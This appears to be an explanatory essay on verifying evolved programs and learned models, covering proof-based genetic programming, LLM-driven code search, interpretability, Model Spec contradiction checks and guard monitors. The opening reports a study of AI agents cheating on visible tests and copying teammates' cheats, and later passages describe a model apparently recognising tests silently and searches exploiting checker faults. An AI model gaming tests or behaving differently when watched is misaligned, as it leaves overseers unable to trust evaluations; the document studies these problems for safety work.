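In an evolutionary search, a trick spreads because high-scoring candidates have more offspring. Cheating can also spread between agents that see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. An engineer who finds a useless candidate in an evolutionary search can remove it before it has offspring, but rejecting an agent's submission is not enough if other agents can still read it.

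## Can an evolved program be proved correct?

A good score on sample inputs guarantees nothing about other inputs, as Feldt's aircraft controllers showed, and a larger sample only gives a better estimate of how often the program fails. Ordinary software has this problem too, but Colin Johnson of the University of Kent points out in *Genetic Programming with Guaranteed Constraints* (2002) that a human programmer has some idea why the code should work. Tests of that code confirm an existing argument, while an evolved program has no such argument behind it. Johnson and several later researchers therefore tried to build proof into the search.

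### A robot that must stay clear of a barrier

Johnson's simulated robot had to follow a moving target while always staying to the right of a moving barrier. Following the target is a matter of degree, so he scored it on 50 simulated runs in the usual way. Staying to the right of the barrier is a strict rule, and he checked it by analysing the program without running it.

Each program had 20 statements. A statement moved the robot in one direction, in some cases only if a sensor reading met a condition. The analysis goes through the statements in order and keeps track of the least and the most the robot could have moved to the right:

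| Statement | Least | Most |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Move 1 right | 1 | 1 |
| If sensor 3 is active, move 1 right | 1 | 2 |

The barrier moved at most 5 units per turn, so a program was safe if it guaranteed a move of more than 5 units whenever the robot was near the barrier. Johnson multiplied a program's score by 3 if it had this guarantee and by 1.8 if the guaranteed move was between 0 and 5 units. The search reported a program as successful only if it had the full guarantee.

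The analysis can reject a safe program. Suppose one statement moves the robot 6 units if sensor 3 is active, and the next moves it 6 units if sensor 3 is not active. The robot always moves 6 units, but the analysis treats the two conditions as unrelated and gives a range of 0 to 12. This kind of error excludes some good candidates from the search but never admits an unsafe one.

In six runs with 50 programs per generation, the search soon spent nearly all its time on programs that satisfied the rule. The best program scored about 31% higher at following the target than a basic one Johnson had written by hand, but the comparison is biased towards the evolved program because the search had selected it on the same cases. The safety guarantee applies beyond those cases, but only if the barrier can't exceed the top speed assumed in the check. If a real barrier could move 10 units in a turn, it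 could hit a robot whose program had passed.

### Why pass or fail is a poor guide

Five years later, in *Genetic Programming with Fitness based on Model Checking* (2007), Johnson based the whole score on proof. He evolved the control logic of a vending machine as a set of states and the transitions between them. In each generation the computer made 20 altered copies of the current best design, and a model checker counted how many required conditions each copy met. The copy that met the most became the new best design.

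| Machine | Conditions | Runs that met them all | Limit on generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee for one coin | 8 | 25 of 30 | 20 |
| Coffee for one coin, tea for two | 17 | 0 of 30 | 30 |

Splitting the specification into conditions gives a faulty design partial credit for those it meets. With only the condition "the machine is correct", every faulty design would have scored zero and the search would have been random. Johnson also added easier conditions as intermediate steps, for example that the machine can reset after serving coffee, alongside the requirement that it must.

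Partial credit for meeting some of the conditions guides the search but doesn't measure safety. On the harder machine, the average run met 14 conditions and seven runs met 16, but the missing condition might be the one that forbids dispensing a drink without payment.

The conditions need to be chosen carefully, because a program can satisfy them without doing its job. A machine that never serves coffee satisfies "Once the machine has served coffee, it must reset", just as GenProg's empty list was always in order. Johnson ruled this out by also requiring that the machine can reach the state of serving coffee.

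Withall (2003), in *The Evolution of Complete Software Systems*, also derived fitness functions from formal specifications, for tasks such as reversing a list. These worked significantly better than pairs of inputs and expected outputs. But his system ran each program on a set of test lists, so a perfect score did not prove the program correct. The search also took much longer as the functions became more complex.

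### Degrees of failure

Even one condition can fail in better and worse ways. Katz and Peled (2008), in *Model Checking-Based Genetic Programming with an Application to Mutual Exclusion*, used this to evolve code that stops two tasks from using a shared resource at the same time. Such code can deadlock, as the Remote Agent did in flight. Katz and Peled imagined a hostile scheduler that chooses which task moves next and tries to make the program break a condition:

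| What happens | Score for the condition |
|---|---|
| The program breaks the condition whatever the scheduler does | 0 |
| The scheduler can reach a point where failure becomes unavoidable | 70 |
| The scheduler can cause a failure only by making bad choices forever | 80 |
| The scheduler can never cause a failure | 100 |

With these numbers, two partly satisfied conditions score more (140) than one fully satisfied and one completely violated (100), which steers the search towards improving several conditions at once. The conditions are also ranked by importance, and a program gets no credit for later ones until it fully satisfies the basic ones, because a badly broken program can satisfy some later conditions trivially.

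| Task | Successful runs | Average length of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid deadlock, using two shared bits | 40% | 128 seconds |
| Let neither task wait forever, using three shared bits | 6% | 397 seconds |
| The same, with "and" and "or" allowed in conditions | 7% | 363 seconds |

The successful runs rediscovered well-known algorithms, including one that Peterson had published. Only 6% of runs succeeded, but the model checker identifies which ones, so the failures only add computing time. At these rates, finding a correct program for the second task would take just under two hours of computing on average. The programs were only a few lines long and controlled just two tasks, and a failed search could not show that no solution existed.

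### Building from proved parts

A search can also start from parts that people have already proved correct. Pei, Lishan and colleagues (2011), in *Hoare Logic-based Genetic Programming*, a group that included Johnson, used statements with three parts: what is true before a piece of code runs, the code, and what is true afterwards. For example:

```
{y = 1}            z := 5       {y = 1 and z = 5}
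{y = 1 and z = 5}  y := y + z   {y = 6}
```

The first line's final condition is the second line's starting condition, so together they prove that if y is 1 at the start, it is 6 at the end. A candidate program is a sequence of such pieces. The computer chains their statements together and counts how many of the required final conditions follow, without running the program.

In the group's example, the search had four pieces of code and three required conditions, and it found a correct sequence in the ninth generation, with eight candidates per generation. This is more a demonstration than a test, since a computer could check all 256 possible sequences of four pieces. The researchers had also worked out by hand the loop that repeated the sequence, so the search only had to fill in the loop's body. Proofs of this kind assume that the program finishes, which has to be proved separately.

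### Turning a failed proof into a test

When a proof attempt fails, the checker can often supply a counterexample, an input on which the program gives a wrong answer. Counterexample-driven genetic programming adds that input to the tests used to score programs. Błądek's *Machine Learning and Formal Verification for Acquisition of Knowledge* (2022) describes the method, which he developed with Krzysztof Krawiec and others.

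Suppose the search has to find a program that returns the larger of two whole numbers, x and y. The specification requires the output to be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. The search starts without any tests, and for simplicity it attempts a proof only when a candidate passes every test so far.

| Candidate | Tests passed | Counterexample | New test: correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
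| x | None yet | x = 0, y = 1 | 1 |
| y | 1 of 1 | x = 2, y = 0 | 2 |
| x + y | 2 of 2 | x = 1, y = 1 | 1 |
| if x > 0 then x, else y | 3 of 3 | x = 1, y = 2 | 2 |
| if x > y then x, else y | 4 of 4 | None | |

The fourth candidate passes all three tests but is wrong, and a search that relied on those tests would have stopped at that candidate. The last candidate is correct for every pair of numbers. If x is greater than y, the output is x, which meets all three conditions. Otherwise the output is y, which is at least x, so it meets them too.

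The tests also guide the search. A pass-or-fail proof would give zero to both the fourth candidate and a program that always outputs 0. On the four tests, the fourth candidate scores three and the other program scores zero. The search will therefore tend to keep the fourth candidate, which is one mutation away from the answer (replacing 0 with y).

A proof attempt is slow, so the system makes one only when a candidate passes a set share of the tests. If this threshold is too high, the search collects too few tests to guide it well, and if it is too low, the solver spends time on hopeless candidates. A threshold of three-quarters worked best on average for Błądek's problems with whole numbers.

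He used 16 such problems and 13 that involved text, with 50 runs of up to 30 minutes on each. None of the programs could contain loops. On the whole-number problems, the best settings found a proved program in 89% of runs. A version that replaced the counterexamples with random inputs managed 63% at best, so the counterexamples were much better tests. Błądek also ran CVC4, a solver that derives a program by logic instead of evolving one:

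| Task | Evolutionary runs that succeeded | Average time when successful | CVC4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of four numbers | 100% | 41 s | Under 0.1 s |
| How many of four numbers are positive | 38% | 841 s | Under 0.1 s |
| Reduce a full name to first name and initial | 100% | 3 s | No solution |
| Reduce a full name to initials | 12% | 375 s | No solution |
| Change hyphens in a phone number to full stops | 2% | 796 s | 15 s |

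CVC4 solved all 16 whole-number problems almost instantly, so evolution's only advantage there was that it often produced shorter programs. Evolution was more useful for text problems, where it solved some that CVC4 did not.

All these proofs show only that a program meets its specification, which may itself be wrong. If somebody left the third condition out of the specification for the larger of two numbers, the solver would accept a program that returned the larger number plus 100.

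### Language models as the source of variation

By 2025, researchers had begun to replace random mutation and crossover with language models. *Formally Verified Code Synthesis for Structured Data Translation* (2026), which concerns data from medical devices, explains that a language model can propose sensible changes based on what the search has already tried, while random changes mostly produce nonsense. The paper also names reliability as a central challenge for this approach.

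The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works:

1. An engineer supplies instructions, an initial program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates.
2. The system takes earlier programs from its database and asks language models to modify them.
3. It compiles and scores the results, then adds the best correct ones to the database. It also keeps some variety so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea.

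"Correct" here means that the evaluator found nothing wrong. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) lists AlphaEvolve among the systems that check candidate programs with tests or by comparing outputs on sample inputs. Feldt's controllers had the same weakness, and a better source of candidates does not remove it. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 39.5% of the programs accepted by another system for speeding up graphics-chip code.

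Other systems use a proof checker as the evaluator. *AutoICE* (2025) starts from a request in ordinary language and evolves C code together with formal annotations that state what the code should do. A candidate scores 1 if the analysis tool Frama-C can process it and 2 if Frama-C's proof component also proves that the code matches the annotations. But a language model wrote both the code and the annotations, so if it misunderstood the request, the proof could succeed on a program that does the wrong thing.

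That scale also gives the search little guidance, since every program that Frama-C can process but not prove gets the same score. The method in *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) gets more information from each attempt. It develops a program and its proof together, using partial proofs, failures and speed measurements to decide what to change. Earlier methods that produced both program and proof from a specification were limited to small functions.

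### Faster code with the same behaviour

Searching is easier when it starts from a correct program and only has to make it faster. Cryptographic code suits this approach because it must be fast and a small mistake can compromise security. Fiat Cryptography is a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output computes the right mathematical function, and the major web browsers use code it generated. A companion system, CryptOpt, makes small changes to such code, for example by reordering instructions, then times each version on the actual chip and keeps the fastest.

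CryptOpt makes only changes that should preserve the code's behaviour, so its fitness function can measure speed alone. But the software that makes the changes could contain bugs, so a separate checker proves that the winning version computes the same function as the original. The developers also proved the checker correct.

Ye and colleagues extended the idea to ordinary software, using Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to write a faster version of each function and prove that it gave the same output as the original for every valid input. The original function served as the specification, so nobody had to write a separate one.

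The model succeeded for 156 of 189 small functions. One function originally found the longest rising sequence in a list by trying every number both in and out, which can take 2ⁿ steps for n numbers. The new version fills in a table in about n² steps and ran more than 4,000 times faster on the benchmark. The median gain over all 189 functions was much smaller, at about 12%. Small gains are hard to measure, and an earlier study had found an average apparent speed-up of 12% between identical programs. Ye and colleagues reduced this error by timing the old and new versions together in nine repeated trials.

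They also tried 17 complete applications, which AI agents had first translated into Lean from languages such as C and Rust. The proved changes made these translations about 12% faster on average, but they still ran at only about 15% of the speed of the original programs. The agents had checked the translations by comparing outputs on test inputs, without proving them correct. The method is therefore more convincing for code already written in Lean than for speeding up existing C programs.

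### Trusting the specification and the checker

Using the old program as the specification also preserves its mistakes. If the old program calculates a drug dose wrongly, the model has to prove that the faster version makes the same error. The proof rules out new errors, but somebody still has to show that the old program does what its users need.

A search is also more likely than a human programmer to find a fault in the checker, because it may try thousands of candidates and keeps whatever the checker accepts. Some of Feldt's controllers got perfect scores because of a numerical error in the simulator, and a fault in a proof checker could likewise let wrong programs pass. Ye and colleagues therefore check every proof in a fresh copy of the software, where the model cannot alter the old function, add convenient assumptions or substitute different code. They still have to trust Lean's compiler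 to turn the proved program into machine instructions that behave the same way.

The separation matters even more when the search can rewrite the agent that writes the proofs. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes a system whose agents can change their own tools and working methods but not the proof checker or the scoring code. An agent's report that it has solved a problem does not count until Lean has checked the proof.

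## Which of these methods work on learned models?

A separate proof checker works equally well whether a person, an evolutionary search or a language model wrote the program, because it examines only the program and the proof. Many of the older methods instead depended on the system's internal workings. A learned model, such as a neural network, behaves according to numbers fitted to data, not rules that someone wrote down.

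| Method | What it needed | Does it work on a learned model? |
|---|---|---|
| Blind rating | Answers that experts can judge | Yes |
| Small changes to the input | The ability to run the system many times | Yes |
| Seeded faults | A way to insert realistic faults | Partly, by training the model to misbehave |
| Rule checking | Separate rules that people can read | Only on written policies for the model |
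| Ripple-down rules | Corrections that affect only certain cases | No, because retraining can change any answer |
| Model checking | A list of states and the steps between them | Mostly on the ordinary software around the model |
| Proof | An exact requirement | Only for narrow properties of fairly simple networks |
| Independent checker | A requirement that is easier to check than the task is to do | Yes, where such a requirement exists |

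Varying the input is as useful for learned models as it was for expert systems. John Rushby recommended sensitivity analysis to NASA in 1988. His 2025 paper with Bloomfield, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, suggests running several copies of a language model on slightly different inputs to look for bias.

Seeding a fault in a learned model takes more work than changing a rule in an expert system, because researchers have to train the model to misbehave in a chosen way. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested a new tool on such a model. AI agents with the tool were better at investigating the model than agents without it. As with the satellite battery adviser GIBUS, a deliberate fault may be easier to find than an accidental one.

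### Why a network has no rules to check

A neural network consists of simple units. In a common type, each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds a constant and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. This invented network has one input, x, and two units:

```
h₁ = max(0, x − 5)
h₂ = max(0, 5 − x)
output = h₁ + h₂
```

It calculates how far x is from 5, and an engineer could rewrite it as two rules:

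```
x > 5 → output = x − 5
x ≤ 5 → output = 5 − x
```

Each rule corresponds to one pattern of units that are on or off. A network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Most of these may never occur, but there would still be far too many rules to read. The rules would also contain only weighted sums, with nothing a doctor could recognise, such as the drug or bacterium named in a MYCIN rule. Large language models have many billions of weights, most of which have no meaning that a specialist could dispute.

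A rule checker would also find little to report in a neural network. An ordinary network gives exactly one output for each input, so it cannot contain a conflict or leave a case without an answer. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) attributes the decline of expert systems partly to inconsistent or incomplete rules. Networks avoid both problems and produce an answer even where an incomplete rule base would have given none, but this does not make their answers any more likely to be right.

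### How far interpretability had come

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a network's internal numbers mean. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break networks down into understandable components and describe how these work together, which would have given reviewers something closer to a rule base. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier (Smith et al., 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

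One of the newer methods translates a model's internal activity, which at any moment is a long list of numbers, into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one language model to describe the list in words and a second to reconstruct it from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the numbers. It does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable.

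The researchers used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model had apparently recognised a test without mentioning this in its output. Other methods supported the finding. The tool's descriptions are still weaker evidence than MYCIN's explanations, because MYCIN could display the rule it was using, whereas these descriptions come from a second model and may be wrong.

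A convincing explanation is not enough to show that an interpretability method works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) reports that several kinds of method give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. It compares this to a famous brain-scanning experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon, and the standard statistics of the time detected a response in its brain. Anyone relying on such a method should therefore try it on a random network first.

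Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what it writes may miss more.

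### Contradictions in a written specification

AI companies also write down how they want their models to behave, as in OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. They use these documents in training and evaluation. Unlike weights, the documents contain rules that people can read, so researchers can look for contradictions.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, looked for inconsistencies in the August 2026 version of the Model Spec. They divided it into 405 rules, each with a condition and a required behaviour. Checking every pair would have taken 81,810 comparisons, so they sorted the rules by topic into 32 groups. Each group contained only rules with the same level of authority, because the Model Spec already gives higher-level rules priority over lower ones.

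A language model, Claude Opus 5, then examined each group five times. To report a contradiction, it had to describe a specific situation in which both rules applied, explain why no response could satisfy both, and show that no exception or example elsewhere in the document settled the matter. Two reviewers checked each report. Xie and colleagues also tried simpler approaches with the same model:

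| Approach | Contradictions reported | Confirmed by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document in one prompt | 16 | 0 |
| Whole document given to an AI agent | 9 | 0 |
| Groups of rules, without the three-part argument | 221 | 3 |
| Groups of rules, with the three-part argument | 13 | 5 |

The difference between three and five confirmed contradictions is too small to mean much, but requiring the argument removed nearly all the false alarms. Most of the false alarms came from overlooking something in the document that resolved the apparent conflict.

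One confirmed contradiction concerns a user who asks the model to add comments to some code and return only the code. The code contains a syntax error. Simplified, the two rules are:

```
transforming_text → leave_everything_else_unchanged
code_for_use      → no_syntax_errors
```

The model breaks the second rule if it leaves the error in place and the first if it corrects it. It also cannot explain the problem, because the user wants only code.

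This resembles the engine adviser whose rules called for both shutting down the engine and holding full thrust. In both cases the two rules have unrelated conditions, and the conflict appears only when somebody finds a situation that triggers both. KB-Reducer calculated such situations after the builders had declared which actions were incompatible. Nobody made such a declaration for the Model Spec, so the language model had to detect that the two requirements, which are usually compatible, conflict when the original code is faulty. It can therefore find contradictions that nobody declared, but its reports are judgements that people must check, whereas KB-Reducer's results followed logically from the rules and declarations.

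The other four confirmed cases involve:

- a local law that requires the model to leave something out and forbids it to admit this;
- a fictional speech in favour of slavery, where one rule calls for a clear condemnation and another for staying in character;
- a request to translate the false sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" for automatic processing, with no room for a correction;
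- a parent who has put a child at risk and asks for reassurance.

The case of the parent does not seem to meet Xie and colleagues' definition, which requires that no response can satisfy both rules. One rule permits the model to be polite to avoid making certain worries worse, and the other forbids flattery. A model can satisfy both by withholding the reassurance, since it does not have to use the permission.

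OpenAI's developers responded positively to the five reports and began internal discussions. Nobody knows how many contradictions the method missed, because the researchers did not plant any as a test and compared rules only within groups. Commercial language models also often refused to analyse the document in depth until the researchers replaced the names of OpenAI and its models, a problem KB-Reducer's users never had.

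In an expert system the rules were the program, so correcting a rule corrected the system's behaviour. A model specification only guides training, so even with a perfectly consistent Model Spec, somebody would still have to test whether the trained model follows it.

### How disagreement reveals gaps

A gap in an expert system's rule base could show up as a missing answer. A language model usually produces an answer even when its specification doesn't cover the case, so researchers need another way to detect gaps in the specification.

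In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for disagreement between models by generating more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50%, with no caveats. Twelve models answered the requests, and a language model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement.

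The researchers then had three of the twelve models judge whether answers from the group's five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. One judge, o3, was also one of those five. A majority of the judges found a problem with all five answers in 9.7% of the cases where the five models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of the cases where they disagreed least. When five quite different answers all seem to break the rules, there may be no answer that complies.

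Other cases revealed gaps in the Model Spec. When a user in danger asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five models refused, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected. The judges passed all the answers because the Model Spec gave them no basis for preferring the more helpful ones.

These figures depend on judges who often disagreed. Their overall kappa was only 0.42, and one judge found problems in 48% of answers while the others did in about 36%. Zhang and colleagues trace most of the disagreements they examined to different readings of the Model Spec. Disagreement therefore helps locate unclear passages, but it makes any measured rate of compliance uncertain. By the judges' majority vote, at least one of the five models had a problem in 24% of randomly chosen requests. This is not an estimate for ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to be difficult.

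Xie and colleagues object that models can disagree because they were trained differently, even when the specification is clear. Conversely, a contradiction produces no disagreement if every model resolves it in the same way, and this problem is worse when the models are closely related. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar method that uses models from different companies because models from one family share biases.

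### Translating policies into logic

Some policies are exact enough to translate into logic, and a solver can then check them much as the older tools checked rule bases. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) applies this to explanations of decisions about eligibility for public benefits. An invented example has two requirements:

```
1. eligible           → income_below_2000
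2. eligible ∧ student → works_20_hours
```

Suppose an AI system tells a student that she is eligible because her income is 1,500, but she works only 10 hours a week. The solver finds that her case, the decision and the requirements cannot all be true. It returns the smallest set of requirements that causes the conflict, in this case only the second, on working hours. An official can look up that provision in the regulations, as KB-Reducer's users could trace a contradiction to particular rules.

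The same technique can check the tests that developers use to grade AI agents. *MANTRA* (2026) describes a tool that translates a policy document and the automatic tests of compliance into logic, then searches for a sequence of actions on which they disagree. If a test would fail an agent for an action the policy allows, the developers can correct the test before they use it.

In these systems a language model may help with the translation, but a conventional solver does the checking. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on legal AI, argues that such a checker can be trusted because it is small, the language model cannot influence it, and its solver uses methods known to be sound.

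However, the solver can only check the translation, which may turn "should" into "must" or leave out an exception. Xie and colleagues kept the Model Spec in ordinary language because the Spec depends heavily on such distinctions. Translation preserves most of the meaning of an income limit or a drug dose, but it loses much of the meaning of a rule about being polite without flattering people.

### What a proof about a network covers

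Engineers can also prove properties of a network itself, typically that for every input in a stated region, the output stays within a stated limit. For example, they might try to prove that the small network above never outputs more than 1 when x is between 4 and 6.

A quick analysis calculates the range of each unit separately. Both h₁ and h₂ can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the analysis allows their sum to be as high as 2, and the proof fails. The separate ranges don't capture the fact that the two units are never on together. Johnson's check on his robot was imprecise for the same reason.

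Splitting the region at 5 fixes this. Below 5, h₁ is always 0 and h₂ is at most 1. Above 5, h₂ is always 0 and h₁ is at most 1. The output is therefore at most 1 in both halves, so the requirement holds for every value of x between 4 and 6. Testing could not establish this, because it can check only finitely many of those values. But each additional unit can double the number of cases, so much of the work in verification tools goes into avoiding splits.

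In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford applied a method of this kind, Reluplex, to an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system used 45 networks of 300 units each. The five inputs were quantities such as distance, angle and speed, so engineers could state meaningful requirements. One requirement was that a network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within given ranges of distance and speed.

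Such requirements are much harder to write for a network that interprets images, because nobody can define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Researchers usually prove robustness instead, showing that no sufficiently small change to the pixels of one particular photograph will alter the network's answer. Later tools could do this for some networks with millions of weights, far fewer than a large language model has.

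Bloomfield and Rushby point out that such proofs work only for fairly simple networks and do not show that a network perceives the world accurately. If a network mistakes a pedestrian in a photograph for a shadow, a robustness proof may show only that it will make the same mistake in every slightly altered copy of that photograph. The proof does not cover photographs of other pedestrians, which may have very different pixel values.

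### Neural networks in an F-15

NASA faced these difficulties in the 2000s, when it flight-tested neural networks in the controls of a modified F-15 fighter. The networks were meant to help a pilot keep control after damage or a mechanical failure. An early version of the system used networks that engineers had trained before the flight. A later version kept adjusting its weights in the air to adapt to an aircraft that no longer responded normally.

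A network with fixed weights is the same in flight as it was on the ground, so earlier tests still apply to it. If a network adapts in flight, those tests cover only its starting point, so NASA also had to check it during the flight. Johann Schumann and colleagues at the Ames Research Center developed a monitor that calculated how uncertain a network's current output was. The aircraft also limited what the network could command, and the pilot could return to the conventional controls.

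John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported the results in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (2007). To simulate a failure, the team froze one of the two movable surfaces of the horizontal tail, and pilots flew in formation with and without the network's help. With the network, the aircraft generally responded better in pitch, but it tended to develop rolling oscillations when the pilot tried to correct its motion. Since a network can evidently improve one part of an aircraft's behaviour while making another worse, there is good reason to have a way of switching the network off.

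Checking a program while it operates is generally called run-time monitoring. Menzies and Pecheur rate its evidence as slightly stronger than that from testing and much weaker than proof. It needs little computing power and works on very large programs, but it can detect problems only in what the program actually does. NASA used it on the 35,000-line control program of K9, an experimental planetary rover. The monitor exposed a flaw in how the program interpreted its plans, and the flaw also appeared in field tests before the programmers fixed it.

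### Guarding the model

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend treating a learned model as an untrusted component and putting an independent checker, or guard, around it. ELEKTRA's safety bag was a checker of this kind for a railway. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers can trust traditional software because they know exactly how it works, but that they lack this knowledge of a learned model and testing cannot make up for it.

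Demonstrating the required failure rates by testing can take years. An engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) works on driver assistance with a target of one failure in 100 million hours. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, testers would need about 300 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, would take more than eight years to reach that total, and a major change to the software could mean starting again.

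A guard reduces the evidence needed about the model if the two fail independently. Suppose the model makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours and the guard misses one such mistake in 10,000. The combination then fails once in 100 million hours, and engineers can test each part separately. But if both parts perform poorly in heavy rain, the guard might miss half of the model's mistakes, and the combination would fail once in 20,000 hours. The guard's accuracy when the model is wrong is therefore more important than its average accuracy.

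Such a guard is easier to build for some jobs than for others. A conventional program can check whether a loading plan keeps an aircraft balanced. A guard that checks whether a car has overlooked a pedestrian must recognise pedestrians too, so it probably needs its own learned model. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby describe the view that nobody can assure the accuracy of a learned model's picture of the world. For such cases they want the guard to be as different as possible from the system it checks. Another engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* makes a similar demand for AI-generated code and compares it to the rule that developers should not test their own work.

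For AI agents, the guard is often a monitor like the one used to detect cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. Engineers would therefore find it hard to estimate how many mistakes such a guard misses.

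Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers should "stop trying to align AI models" and instead build systems that use untrusted models safely. They consider alignment (training a model to behave as people intend) intractable for models whose workings nobody understands.

### Do the old comparisons mislead?

Batarseh, Freeman and Huang (2021), however, call standard methods of verification and validation inadequate for AI. Their review of more than 200 papers published since 1985, *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance*, argues that an AI system can learn and adapt, so errors may appear after it has changed itself. This objection is strongest for systems that keep learning in use, like the F-15's. A language model whose weights stay fixed after release suits the older methods better, although what it reads during a task can still change its behaviour.

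The size and variety of the input are a bigger problem. Rushby and Crow could sort every input to the astronaut's backpack program into 11 groups, but nobody can do this for everything a person might type. Zhang and colleagues' set of 300,000 requests was large by 1990s standards, but it covered only one kind of difficulty, and the researchers could not calculate what share of real conversations it represented.

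A general-purpose model also lacks the single job that the older methods depended on. An engineer can list the ways a reactor adviser might cause harm and then decide how reliable it has to be, but a general assistant may both write software and answer medical questions. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that correctness is hard to specify or check for such systems. They add that a system can cause harm while doing exactly what its user wants, for example by helping somebody make a weapon. A guard that only checks whether answers are correct would not prevent this.

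This problem is partly an old one, because many expert systems also lacked adequate requirements. Rushby therefore proposed stating a minimum competency. Developers can still set specific limits without defining good work in general, such as forbidding an agent to delete files outside its own folder. But such rules cover less of the possible harm as the agent's jobs become more varied.

A more fundamental difference is that a learned model may recognise when it is being tested. MYCIN gave the same advice for the same facts whether the patient was real or not. The examination of Claude Opus 4.6 found cases where the model appeared to recognise a test without revealing this in its output. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, results from blind panels, simulators and seeded situations may not apply to ordinary use. Testers need situations that the model cannot distinguish from real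 ones, or reliable evidence from inside the model, because more test cases of the same kind would not help.

This also weakens the case for giving up on alignment. Bloomfield and Rushby want guards that are "demonstrably more reliable" than the systems they monitor, but they expect many guards for language models to use AI. Engineers would then have to demonstrate the reliability of a learned model. This may be easier for a guard, because its job is narrower than that of the model it checks. But if the guard is another general-purpose language model, engineers still need a way to show that its training has made it behave as they intend.
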